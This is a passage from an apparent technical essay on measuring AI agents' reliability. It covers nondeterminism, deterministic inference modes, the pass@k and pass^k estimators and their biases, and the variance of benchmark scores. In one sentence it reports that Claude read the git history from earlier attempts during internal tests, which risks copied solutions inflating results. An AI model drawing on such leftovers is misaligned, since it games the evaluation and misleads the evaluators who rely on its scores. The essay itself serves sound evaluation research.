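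Under a time limit, a slow run can fail a task that a faster run would pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that changing the scaffold from Codex to Terminus-2, with the same OpenAI model, lowered accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so Terminus-2 was running out of time. Server load can have a similar effect if slow responses push a run past its limit. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day and suspect server load is the cause, but they haven't measured it. They suggest running an evaluation at several times of day and on several days.

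Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to choose its resources and gives every task eight hours. The strongest models now rarely or never reach that limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached it, and its running times varied widely. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

Over longer periods, tasks that download software from the network can break or become easier as that software changes. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine depended on external software that had changed since the benchmark was created, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the corrections left the ranking of 19 agents nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order),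 but raised scores by up to 12 points. Comparing a new agent's score on the corrected version with an old agent's score on the original could therefore be badly misleading.

Infrastructure can even determine which tasks an evaluation includes. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

### Tests and graders that change their verdict

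A checker can also give different grades to the same work. A test might depend on timing, on the order in which other tests run, or on a network connection. Programmers call such a test flaky. If a checker rejects correct work with probability $f$ and accepts wrong work with probability $g$, an agent with a true success probability $p$ will appear to have

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

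If the checker wrongly rejected one correct solution in twenty, an agent that always solves the task ($p = 1$) would have an observed success rate of 95%. Ten runs would have a 40% chance of including at least one recorded failure, which would make the agent look unreliable.

A flaky test is different from one that is consistently wrong, such as the SWE-bench test that requires the name `get_annotation` and rejects the same patch every time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixes both kinds of problem in the instructions, environments or checkers of 19 tasks.

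When the grader is itself a language model, it's subject to the same random draws and rounding effects as the agent. The most direct way to isolate this variation is to grade the same finished work repeatedly, since any change in the grade must then come from the grader. Terminal-Bench 3.0 made this easier by saving the agent's files and passing them to a separate container for grading. From version 4.0, the benchmark's version numbers also show what a change requires. A new first number means evaluators must run the agents again, a new second number means they only need to regrade the saved work, and a new third number means the old results still stand.

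### How a small difference becomes a different outcome

Most flipped tokens don't affect whether the code works, but some change a command and therefore what the agent finds out. The trajectories that Bjarnason and colleagues compared typically diverged within the first 1% of the text.

One of their examples is a task to make `Paginator`, a class in the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, usable directly in a Python loop. Two runs of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched only the file where it assumed the class was, while the second searched the whole directory and examined more of the code. Both found the right file, but the first run failed because it inserted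 the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. The second inserted it correctly and passed.

The example shows how a difference can spread, but it doesn't prove that the phrase at token 94 decided the outcome. The first run's narrow search had found the right file, and the mistake that made it fail came later. To test the phrase's effect, researchers would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates. If both versions led to success about half the time, the phrase would only mark where the runs separated.

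Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, but Devstral-2 in nano-agent got the same result in all five runs on about 73% of the tasks. The first difference between runs matters most on tasks that the agent could either solve or fail.

Later choices may be more informative. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) examines 2,500 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified tasks from five combinations of model and scaffold. The choice of file was too coarse to explain why one run failed and another succeeded, but the choice of function within it and the way the agent finished its work gave clearer signals, as in the Django case. The paper compares different agents rather than repeated runs of one agent, so it can only suggest where repeated runs might diverge.

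Agents that operate office software through its graphical interface show the same pattern. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. The paper attributes these swings to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because early differences have more time to grow. Their experiment doesn't test this, since they didn't compare otherwise similar tasks of different lengths. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to notice a mistake. Running the code would have exposed the broken syntax in the Django example, for instance.

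### Deterministic inference and its cost

One way to keep batch size from affecting rounding is to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, a property called batch invariance. For example, a kernel processing a text of 1,000 tokens might normally split it into four pieces of 250 when the server has spare capacity, and into fewer pieces when it is busy. Thinking Machines Lab's version uses a fixed piece size whatever the load. If that size is 256 tokens, the text is always split into three pieces of 256 and a last piece of 232.

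vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, both offer modes based on this idea. They don't require temperature 0. In SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the documentation explains that each request can have its own seed, so the same seed always gives the same response and different seeds give different ones. An early test by the developers, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), compared the normal and deterministic modes over 50 trials. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the deterministic mode always produced one.

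According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's batch-invariant mode now works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel processors. It previously required the newer H100 generation, according to an earlier version of the documentation. The developers have tested dozens of models but still label the feature beta.

The main drawback is slower speed, because a fixed order prevents the kernels from adapting to the load. Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. More recently, Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced the number of tokens generated per second by up to 74%. One user's request can also slow down everyone else's. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by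 56% when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer.

Both papers propose faster methods. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the ordinary fast kernels always add in the same order. It was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes computation when few requests are active. *LLM-42*'s system generates text normally, checks it with a fixed-order computation, and goes back if the tokens differ. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it discarded 24% of the tokens for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model and 45% for a model of similar size that sends each token through only a few of its specialised parts, called experts. Rounding may make such a model choose a different expert, which would change the result by much more than the last digit.

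The deterministic modes also have gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the complete set of next-token scores, bit by bit, under four kinds of change: the batch size, how the software divided a long prompt, whether the model had just generated the text or received it as a prompt, and whether earlier computation was stored or redone. The last two are especially relevant to coding agents, because the scaffold sends the whole history back at every step and the server may no longer have the earlier computation stored.

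With Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations and one of the two SGLang configurations passed every test, while the other matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and supplied text. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches under every kind of change. These results show that batch invariance alone may not be enough, but not how often an agent would take a different path, because a mismatch in the last bits doesn't necessarily change a token. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that it is deterministic under stated assumptions, but it currently works only on a single GPU.

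Deterministic inference modes can make only the model's part of a run repeatable. If a test command reports 0.41 seconds in one run and 0.43 in the next, the model's context now contains different input. To repeat a whole trajectory, the evaluator must also control the clock, the files, the network and anything else that appears in the tool results. The guarantee also ends when the hardware, software version or number format changes. These modes are for people who run a model themselves, so they don't help customers whose provider doesn't offer them.

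### The same wrong answer every time

An agent with perfectly deterministic inference and an unchanging environment has zero run-to-run variance, but its success rate can also be zero. If its one answer to the `parse_price` task is run C's patch, which turns a price of "0" into no price at all, it will write that faulty patch in every run. Qin and colleagues make the same point with a program that always outputs zeros, which is fully deterministic and useless. A possible real example is the expense task from *SaaS-Bench*, where a model called Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs.

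Determinism means that the same input gives the same output. Reliability means that the output is nearly always right, including on inputs that differ slightly. An agent can have either property without the other. For example, an agent that writes a different correct patch each time is reliable but not deterministic.

A fixed seed can also hide uncertainty without reducing it. With one seed, a deterministic version of the earlier agent, which solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.5, might solve 46 tasks, and it would solve the same 46 in every repetition. With another seed it might solve 53. Scores would still have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, but someone who repeated only the first seed would get 46 every time and might think the measurement was exact. A small change in the prompt can act like a new seed. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes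 to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples shifted models' scores substantially.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues on similar grounds against any deterministic inference, because a single fixed answer hides what a model can do and how it can fail. This is a good objection to judging a model by one answer at temperature 0, but a weaker objection to deterministic inference with seeds, since an evaluator can run a hundred different seeds, see the spread of outcomes, and still reproduce any one of them.

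Determinism is valuable because it makes a particular run reproducible, which helps in debugging and in safety evaluations, where someone may need to replay a rare failure. It would also let researchers test the Django case properly, by restoring the run at token 94, changing only the phrase, and continuing both versions with the same set of seeds.

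## What pass@k and pass^k measure

If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ in each run, its chance of failing $k$ independent runs in a row is $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one of the runs succeeds is whatever remains, and the chance that all of them succeed is $p$ multiplied by itself $k$ times:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

A benchmark score is the average of these values over the tasks. When $k = 1$, both metrics equal $p$. As $k$ grows, the gap between them widens unless $p$ is 0 or 1.

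| $p$ | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 65.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 72.9% | over 99.9% | 34.9% |

The metric pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) supplied the standard way to estimate it. That paper tested an early OpenAI model, also called Codex, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure whether a customer-service agent gets the same request right every time. In this benchmark, a second language model plays a shopper or an airline passenger, so the wording of the conversation changes from run to run while the request stays the same.

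### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

In practice $p$ is unknown. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to run the agent $k$ times on each task and record whether any run succeeded. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each task contributes a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 attempts per problem, for values of $k$ up to 100, and calculated how often a group of $k$ attempts picked from those 200 would include a success.

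Suppose $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ different runs out of $n$. Of these groups, $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes. The estimates for one task are therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

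If two of four runs pass and two fail, the runs form six possible pairs. One pair has two passes, one has two failures and four have one of each, so the estimate is 5/6 for pass@2 and 1/6 for pass^2.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole experiment. For pass^k, any $k$ different runs are independent attempts, so they all succeed with probability $p^k$. The formula averages over every group of $k$ runs, so its expected value is also $p^k$. But the groups overlap, so the 45 pairs from ten runs carry far less information than 45 pairs that share no runs.

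Using the observed success rate $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives biased estimates of pass@k and pass^k, although *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) defines pass^k this way, as $(c/n)^k$. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), this amounts to drawing $k$ results from the $n$ runs with replacement, so the same run can count more than once. On average, the pass^k estimate is too high because one success can count several times, and the pass@k estimate is too low because one failure can. Chen and colleagues found that the pass@k underestimate did not fully disappear even with more than $5k$ samples.

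### Eight passes in ten runs

Suppose an agent passes a task in eight of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and only one leaves out both failures, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is $0.8^8$, or 16.8%. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because every group of eight runs contains at least six passes.

Neither figure for pass^8 deserves much trust. If the true $p$ is 0.8, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and ten runs could give any of these results:

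| Passes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimate is right on average only because an occasional 100% offsets many values near zero. The plug-in estimate happens to be exactly right after eight passes, but on average it is 12 points too high.

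*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. Ten runs are too few to support such a precise claim. After eight passes in ten runs, a standard 95% interval for $p$ goes from about 0.49 to 0.94, which puts the chance of eight successes in a row anywhere from under 1% to over 60%. The paper's reliability study used 16 runs per case, which is better but still coarse. On a task about refund eligibility, its estimates of pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%, a difference of one failed run, since 14 passes out of 16 give 23% and 15 give 50%.

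A perfect record can overstate an agent's reliability. An agent that passes each run with probability $p = 0.9$ has a 35% chance of passing ten runs out of ten. Its estimated pass^8 is then 100%, while the true value is 43%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero in this case, so the error bar has zero width even though the estimate is wrong.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise but not the bias. For 100 tasks with $p = 0.8$ and ten runs each, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 would typically land within about 3 points of 16.8%, and the plug-in estimate within about 3 points of 28.7%. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, uses at least $2k$ runs per problem to estimate pass@k, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends $2k$ to $4k$. The same numbers of runs suit pass^k, since swapping successes and failures turns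 one estimator into the other. But these rules are for benchmark averages. The refund task had exactly $2k$ runs, and one failure still moved its estimate by 27 points. With only ten runs of a single task, it is better to report a small $k$. Eight passes in ten runs give an estimated pass^2 of 62%, close to the 64% that $p = 0.8$ implies.

### Two agents that both score 50%

The two agents described earlier both average 50 out of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 50, while agent B solves each task with probability 0.5.

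| $k$ | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Agent A always gets the same result when it repeats a task, so its pass@k and pass^k are equal for every k. Ten attempts by agent B will almost certainly include both a success and a failure.

A and B have the same average score but different pass^k values, so pass^k can't be calculated from the average alone. Raising 50% to the power $k$ gives the correct pass^k for B but not for A. The error can be large on real benchmarks because they mix easy and hard tasks. On Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61.2%. Raising that to the eighth power gives 2%, but the measured pass^8 was almost 25% because the agent handled some requests successfully nearly every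 time.

The corresponding shortcut for pass@k, which treats every problem as having the average success rate, gives too high an estimate. Chen and colleagues' model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. If every problem had that same chance, 100 samples per problem would solve practically all of them, but the model solved only 70.2% that way. For three example problems, the paper gives success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred attempts are almost certain to produce a success on each of the first two, but have only a 39% chance of producing one on the third. Part of the increase from one sample to 100 may also come from temperature, which the researchers tuned separately for each $k$. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

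The correct procedure is to calculate the metric for each task and then average the results. Raising the average success rate to the power $k$ instead gives the probability that the agent succeeds on $k$ randomly chosen tasks, with one run each. With GPT-4o, eight customers with randomly chosen requests would all get what they asked for about 2% of the time. The 25% is the chance that the agent handles one randomly chosen request correctly in all eight repetitions.

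*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) reports an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%, and attributes these figures to "empirical testing". They probably come from a calculation, because they are the values that the formulas give for $p = 0.7$ on every task, and El Filali and Bedar use the same numbers as a hypothetical example. A measured benchmark with an average of 70% and tasks of mixed difficulty would show a smaller gap between the two.

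*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.25. But the ratio also depends on how often an agent succeeds. An agent with $p = 0.9$ on every task scores 0.81 and one with $p = 0.1$ scores 0.01, even though two runs on the same task disagree equally often for both agents.

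### What a second attempt adds

For one task, pass@2 is $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$, and pass^2 is $p^2$. Comparing each with a single run gives

$$\text{pass@}2 - \text{pass@}1 = (2p - p^2) - p = p(1-p)$$
$$\text{pass@}1 - \text{pass\textasciicircum}2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Going from one run to two raises pass@k by as much as it lowers pass^k. The gain comes from cases where the first run fails and the second passes, and the loss comes from cases where the first passes and the second fails. These two orders are equally likely when the runs are independent, so the gain equals the loss.

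The within-task spread $V$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all tasks. It is zero for agent A and 0.25, the highest possible value, for agent B. For any mix of tasks, pass@2 is higher than pass@1 by $V$, and pass^2 is lower than pass@1 by the same amount.

The chance that two runs of a task disagree is $2V$, since the pass can come first or second. The *AgentLens* runs described earlier disagreed on about 26% of the test points, so $V$ was about 0.13. Always choosing the better of two attempts would have raised that agent's pass rate by about 13 percentage points, and requiring both attempts to pass would have lowered it by the same amount.

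To estimate $V$ from $c$ successes in $n$ runs of each task, one can average

$$\frac{c\,(n-c)}{n\,(n-1)}$$

over the tasks. This is the share of ordered pairs of runs in which the first passes and the second fails. Eight passes in ten runs give 16/90, or 0.178. The estimate needs at least two runs per task.

$V$ also determines how much a benchmark score varies between runs. If the tasks' results are independent, the variance of the score from one run of $M$ tasks is $V/M$. For agent B, this gives the standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$, or 5 points. $V$ can also be estimated from an observed standard deviation. DeepSWE-preview's score on 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points in one configuration, which implies a $V$ of about 0.11 and a gain of roughly 11 points from a second attempt.

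On a hard task that the agent solves with probability $p = 0.1$, allowing three attempts raises the chance of passing by 17.1 percentage points, while requiring all three to succeed lowers it by 9.9 points. On an easy task with $p = 0.9$, the gain is 9.9 points and the loss is 17.1. The gain and loss are equal at $p = 0.5$. Extra attempts therefore help most on tasks that the agent usually fails, and requiring consistent success lowers the pass rate most on tasks that it usually solves.

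### When the runs are not independent

All of these formulas require independent runs, and files left over from earlier runs can break that independence. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had looked at the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier attempts. Ten successes might then be one solution and nine copies, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would do from a clean start. A shared problem, such as too little memory, can also make several runs fail together.

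Independence can also fail when every run starts clean, if a hidden condition varies over time. Suppose a provider alternates between two builds of a model, one with $p = 0.9$ on a task and the other with $p = 0.5$, for an average of 0.7. Three runs on randomly chosen days would all succeed 34.3% of the time, but three runs on the same day use the same build and all succeed 42.7% of the time, the average of $0.9^3$ and $0.5^3$. Running on the same day also lowers pass@3 from 97.3% to 93.7%, because on some days all the retries use the weaker build. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves for pass^k that when runs share a varying condition, the chance that all succeed is at least the average success probability raised to the power $k$.

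No estimator can correct for this if all the runs come from one day, since the data contain only one build. The evaluator should arrange the test runs like the attempts the metric is meant to describe. If a developer will launch ten attempts at once, the evaluator should also launch ten at once, and repeat the batch on other days.

### Counting tests as attempts

A cruder mistake is to count tests instead of attempts in the estimator. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that sets $n$ to the number of tests run on one submission and $c$ to the number that pass. A submission that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%. Each is a single failed attempt, and their scores differ only because one task has more tests. Tests of the same program aren't independent attempts, and a user can't combine the passing parts of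 a broken program into a working one.

In a simulation with three artificial agents, this error produced scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct calculation gave 0% to 12%. Jiang and colleagues present the error as current practice, but the only faulty program they show is their own benchmark, CodeBench, so it isn't clear how common the error is. Their corrected metric is confusingly named "reliability@k", but it is ordinary pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs.

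They also ran Claude Code once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. It passed 80% of the tests on average but solved only one task. In one failure, the edited code still passed all 644 tests that had passed before, but neither of the two tests for the requested change. Counting those 646 tests as attempts would give the patch 98% even on the strict metric, pass^5, although it did not fix the issue.

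### Is pass@k "mostly bunk"?

Even a correct pass@k can mislead. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, argues that the metric is "exponentially forgiving" and illustrates this with dice. If rolling a six counts as a pass, an ordinary die has a pass@3 of 42% (the post gives 45%, a small slip) and a pass@10 of about 84%. A twenty-sided die with one winning face wins only 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker points out that people who use agents are much less forgiving. They consider a tool that works once in ten tries junk, and their work often has several steps that must all succeed. Brooker considers pass^k a much better metric for these users.

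This is a good argument against using pass@k to describe what a user will experience. It is a weaker argument that a suitable $k$ can make anything look good, because a larger $k$ raises the score only on tasks with $p$ above zero. Agent A stays at 50% however many attempts it gets, and Chen and colleagues' model still failed almost 30% of HumanEval after 100 samples per problem. A large $k$ can distort pass^k as well, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a pass^100 of only 37%. Pass^k also doesn't exactly describe work with several different steps, because it measures repeated success on the same task.

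Brooker allows an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. The chance that every attempt fails then falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the cost grows linearly. With $p = 0.5$, ten independent attempts cost ten times as much as one and all fail less than 0.1% of the time. Many programming tasks come close to this, because tests can reject bad attempts automatically. El Filali and Bedar also accept pass@k where a person selects the best output. That is reasonable for a list of ideas, which takes a minute to read, but a developer who has to review ten long patches may lose all the time the agent saved.

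Without a good checker to choose among the samples, pass@k is only an upper limit on the score a developer can obtain. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of $k$ samples. With 100 samples per problem from an improved version of their model, choosing this way solved 77.5% of HumanEval. Choosing the sample with the highest average token log-probability solved 44.5%, not much better than the 37.7% from one sample.

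Pass@k can also help identify broken tasks. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model never solves a task in 100 attempts, the task is most likely broken, rather than the agent incapable. Comparing pass@k with pass^k can also show how training has improved a model. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks in five areas. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the area. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same, while pass^k improved more noticeably. The training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and had added few new ones. Either pass@20 or the average alone would have been misleading, and Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together, with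 error bars.

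## Variance as noise when two agents are compared

Run-to-run variance is noise when the goal is to find which of two agents has the higher average success rate. Each agent has a true average, the mean of its success probabilities $p$ over the tasks, and each benchmark run measures that average with some random error. Averaging over many runs reduces the error. Variance is more than noise when the goal is to find how often ten attempts at a task include at least one success, or how often all ten succeed, because the average alone doesn't determine either rate.

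Comparing two agents on one run each can easily rank them in the wrong order. Suppose each agent's score on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2}$, or 2.1 points. If the agents are equally good, one of them will lead by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. If one is truly 2 points better, it will score lower than the other about 17% of the time.

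Jarmak had this problem when comparing two configurations on five tasks. One configuration led by 0.054, entirely because it scored 0.300 higher on a single task. After three runs per configuration, the lead was 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The two configurations had identical scores on the task that had produced the original lead.

### The spread of a benchmark score

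Let $X_i$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ in a given run and 0 if it fails. The variance of $X_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$. The score on $M$ tasks is the sum of the $X_i$ divided by $M$. If the tasks' results are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$:

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{V}{M} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{V}{M}}$$

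The within-task spread $V$ is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of the score on 500 independent tasks cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or 2.24 points. The observed standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to the earlier estimate of $V$, about 0.11. The limit is lower for agents that solve almost all tasks or very few, because $V$ cannot exceed $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the average score. For an agent that averages 90% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation is at most 1.34 points.

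Evaluators can estimate $V$ roughly before repeating any runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that most benchmarks fit a simple model of task difficulty in which $V$ is about half of $a(1-a)$. For the twelve configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, this predicts standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points, and the observed ones were 0.7 to 1.8. But the estimate can be badly wrong. For GPT-6 Astra on the 50 desktop tasks described earlier, it is 0.056, while the five runs give 0.008.

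With repeated runs, the results on individual tasks give a much more precise estimate of $\sigma$ than the total scores do. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success. The variance estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual tasks. The corresponding error in $\sigma$ was about a third using the totals and less than 2% using the individual tasks.

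*SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The average score (pass@1) was 17.94%, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. Pass@2 was 23.89%, and $V$ equals pass@2 minus pass@1, which is about 0.06 here. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points, nearly three times the observed figure, so the six scores were probably close together by luck.

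The formula leaves out disturbances that affect many tasks at once, such as an hour of degraded service at the provider. Suppose half of all benchmark runs fall in such hours, which lower the score by 4 points. This shared variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, and it raises the overall standard deviation from 1.5 to $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2}$, or 2.5 points. A larger benchmark would reduce the 1.5 but not the 2. A standard deviation of the totals well above $\sqrt{V/M}$ is therefore a sign of a shared disturbance.

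If evaluators run one agent on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and conditions are worse on Tuesday, the comparison has a systematic error, as it would if the agents had different resource settings. More runs on the same days won't remove this error. Evaluators can guard against it by alternating the two agents, so that periods of poor conditions affect both.

### These tasks, or tasks like these

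The formula $V/M$ treats the tasks as fixed. The earlier agent that always solves the same 50 tasks out of 100 has no run-to-run variance. But if someone replaced the tasks with 100 new ones of the same kind, its score would typically move by about 5 points, because each new task would have an even chance of being one it can solve.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the two quantities benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own tasks, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the tasks that could have been included. The US standards agency NIST published their work, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

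Let $D$ be the variance of $p$ from task to task, which measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. With $n$ runs of each of $M$ tasks, the standard errors are

$$\text{these tasks: } \sqrt{\frac{V}{nM}} \qquad\qquad \text{tasks like these: } \sqrt{\frac{D + V/n}{M}}$$

More runs shrink $V/n$ but leave $D$ unchanged. For a single run, $V$ and $D$ add up to $a(1-a)$, so DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4% in R2E-Gym and its $V$ of 0.11 give a $D$ of about 0.11 as well. Its standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

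| Benchmark runs | These 500 tasks | Tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The last 90 runs reduce the uncertainty about similar tasks by less than 0.1 points. Tripling the number of tasks, with ten runs of each, would reduce it to 0.9 points.

The formula for similar tasks also assumes that the benchmark's tasks are independent draws from a larger population. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this assumption concerns how the benchmark was built, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. SWE-bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 projects, and an agent that handles one Django task well may handle others well too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for such groups of related tasks. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

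Most comparisons are meant to show which agent does better on tasks similar to the ones tested, since few people need an agent to fix a bug that someone fixed years ago. Wang makes an exception for cases where the particular tasks are the goal, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem. Another such case is a company's suite of tasks that its agent must keep solving.

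Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. In a simple version, the chance that agent $j$ solves task $i$ is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \text{ability}_j - \text{difficulty}_i$$

where the difficulties come from a bell curve. Fitting all the agents together lets the results of each one help to estimate the difficulty of the tasks for the others. Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 models and three question-answering benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, it gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averaging but needs more assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

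The statistical models also separate $V$ from $D$. NIST compares two sets of questions on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the tested models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent across runs and varied less between questions. More runs would therefore help more with the logic questions, and more questions would help more with the table problems.

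The intraclass correlation expresses the same split as one number, $D/(D+V)$. It is 1 for the agent that always solves the same 50 tasks, 0 for an agent with $p = 0.5$ on every task, and about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can find and combine facts from several documents.

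They also advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. This is a poor rule, because the correlation depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent's consistency. Suppose an agent has $p = 0.9$ on half the tasks and $p = 0.1$ on the rest, and a new version has $p = 0.9$ on all of them. Average success rises from 50% to 90% and $V$ stays at 0.09, but the correlation falls from 0.64 to zero.

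### How many runs a comparison needs

A comparison can find a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second. With $n$ benchmark runs per agent, the gap between the two average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. An observed gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\Delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

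$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times \sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs per agent for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations that they observed:

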